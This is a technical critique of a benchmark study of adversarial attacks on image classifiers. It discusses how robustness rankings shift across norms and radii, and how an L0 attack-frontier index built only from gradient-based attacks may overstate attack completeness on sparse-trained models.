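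All ten ImageNet models were trained against L-infinity perturbations, and their ranks vary less across norms. Even so, two models with similar robust accuracy under L-infinity (45.3% and 46.1%) differ widely under L1 (8.1% and 36.1%).

Rankings also change with the radius within a single norm. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places across the ten radii tested with AutoAttack. Some movement is inevitable, because rankings at a very small radius mostly reflect clean accuracy. Under L-infinity, only one pair of models was found to reverse order beyond the standard leaderboard radius, so that radius may be less misleading there than the number of changed ranks suggests.

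### What the L0 index leaves out

Under L0, the 12,000-query ensemble has an index of 98.1% to 99.8% on the held-out models. Scionis and colleagues conclude that it reaches the frontier reliably. But the frontier comes from only three gradient-based attacks (σ-zero, PDPGD and FMN), which use up to 45,000 queries per image in total over 15 runs each. The high index therefore means that about a quarter of those queries nearly matches their combined result. It doesn't measure how many adversarial examples all three attacks missed.

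The four-image example shows how much this could matter. Attacks A and B together have an index of 1. Suppose someone adds a random search that fools the model on image 4 with 4 changes instead of 8. The frontier's distances become 2, 4, 6 and 4, so its curve now reaches zero at 6 changes. The index of A and B together falls to (6 − 4.5) / (6 − 4) = 0.75, although neither attack has changed.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks and can't reliably test defences with masked gradients. AttackBench has the same limitation. One of its five CIFAR-10 models has masked gradients, but its designers left gradient-free attacks for later work. If masked gradients cause every attack in the pool to fail on the same images, the frontier will be too high, but the attacks' indexes can still look excellent.

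The limitation is especially important for C15 and C16 because they appear to be sAT and sTRADES, the sparse-trained models on which Sparse-RS was by far the strongest attack in Zhong and Liu's tests. Both pairs come from the same research group and were trained with a limit of 120 pixels.

C15 and C16 were also the hardest models for the new L0 ensemble. After 4,000 queries, its index was 91.1% on C15 and 92.5% on C16, compared with at least 95.8% on every other model. After 12,000 queries, the index was still lowest on these two models, at 98.2% and 98.1%.

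The defence rankings confirm that the smaller budget overestimated the robustness of C15 and C16. When the budget was raised from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, C11's L0 score rose from 46.2% to 50.1%. Extra queries can't increase C11's distances, so the area under the defence frontier must have shrunk by at least about 8%. C16's score barely changed, so its average distance must also have shrunk by at least about 8%. For C15, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 13%.

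It is unclear whether random search would lower these distances further, because there appears to be no published comparison of σ-zero with Sparse-RS on sAT or sTRADES. The large gap between Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS doesn't settle the question, since σ-zero may find many of the adversarial examples that Sparse-PGD missed.

Results on other models suggest that random search can break images that σ-zero misses. In the longer σ-zero runs by Cinà and colleagues, Sparse-RS had a higher success rate than σ-zero at 24 features on three of ten MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. Its largest lead was 2.0 percentage points, on the model by Carmon and colleagues, so at least 2% of the test images withstood σ-zero but not Sparse-RS. The restarts and targeted runs in the new ensemble might break some of these images, but the test did not include them.

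Scionis and colleagues' data may already contain part of the answer. They plot an L0 curve for C16 but don't report robust accuracy at any particular number of changes. If C16 is sTRADES and its curve is below 61.7% at 20 features, gradient-based attacks have beaten the published sparse-AutoAttack result at 20 pixels despite the stricter limit. If the curve is above 61.7%, the comparison is inconclusive.

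A direct test would be to run Sparse-RS on C15 and C16 with several feature limits and record, for each image, the smallest limit at which it fools the model. Scionis and colleagues' method needs only these distances to add an attack to the pool, so nobody would have to rerun the other attacks. The new frontier would show how much of the 98% index depends on excluding random search.
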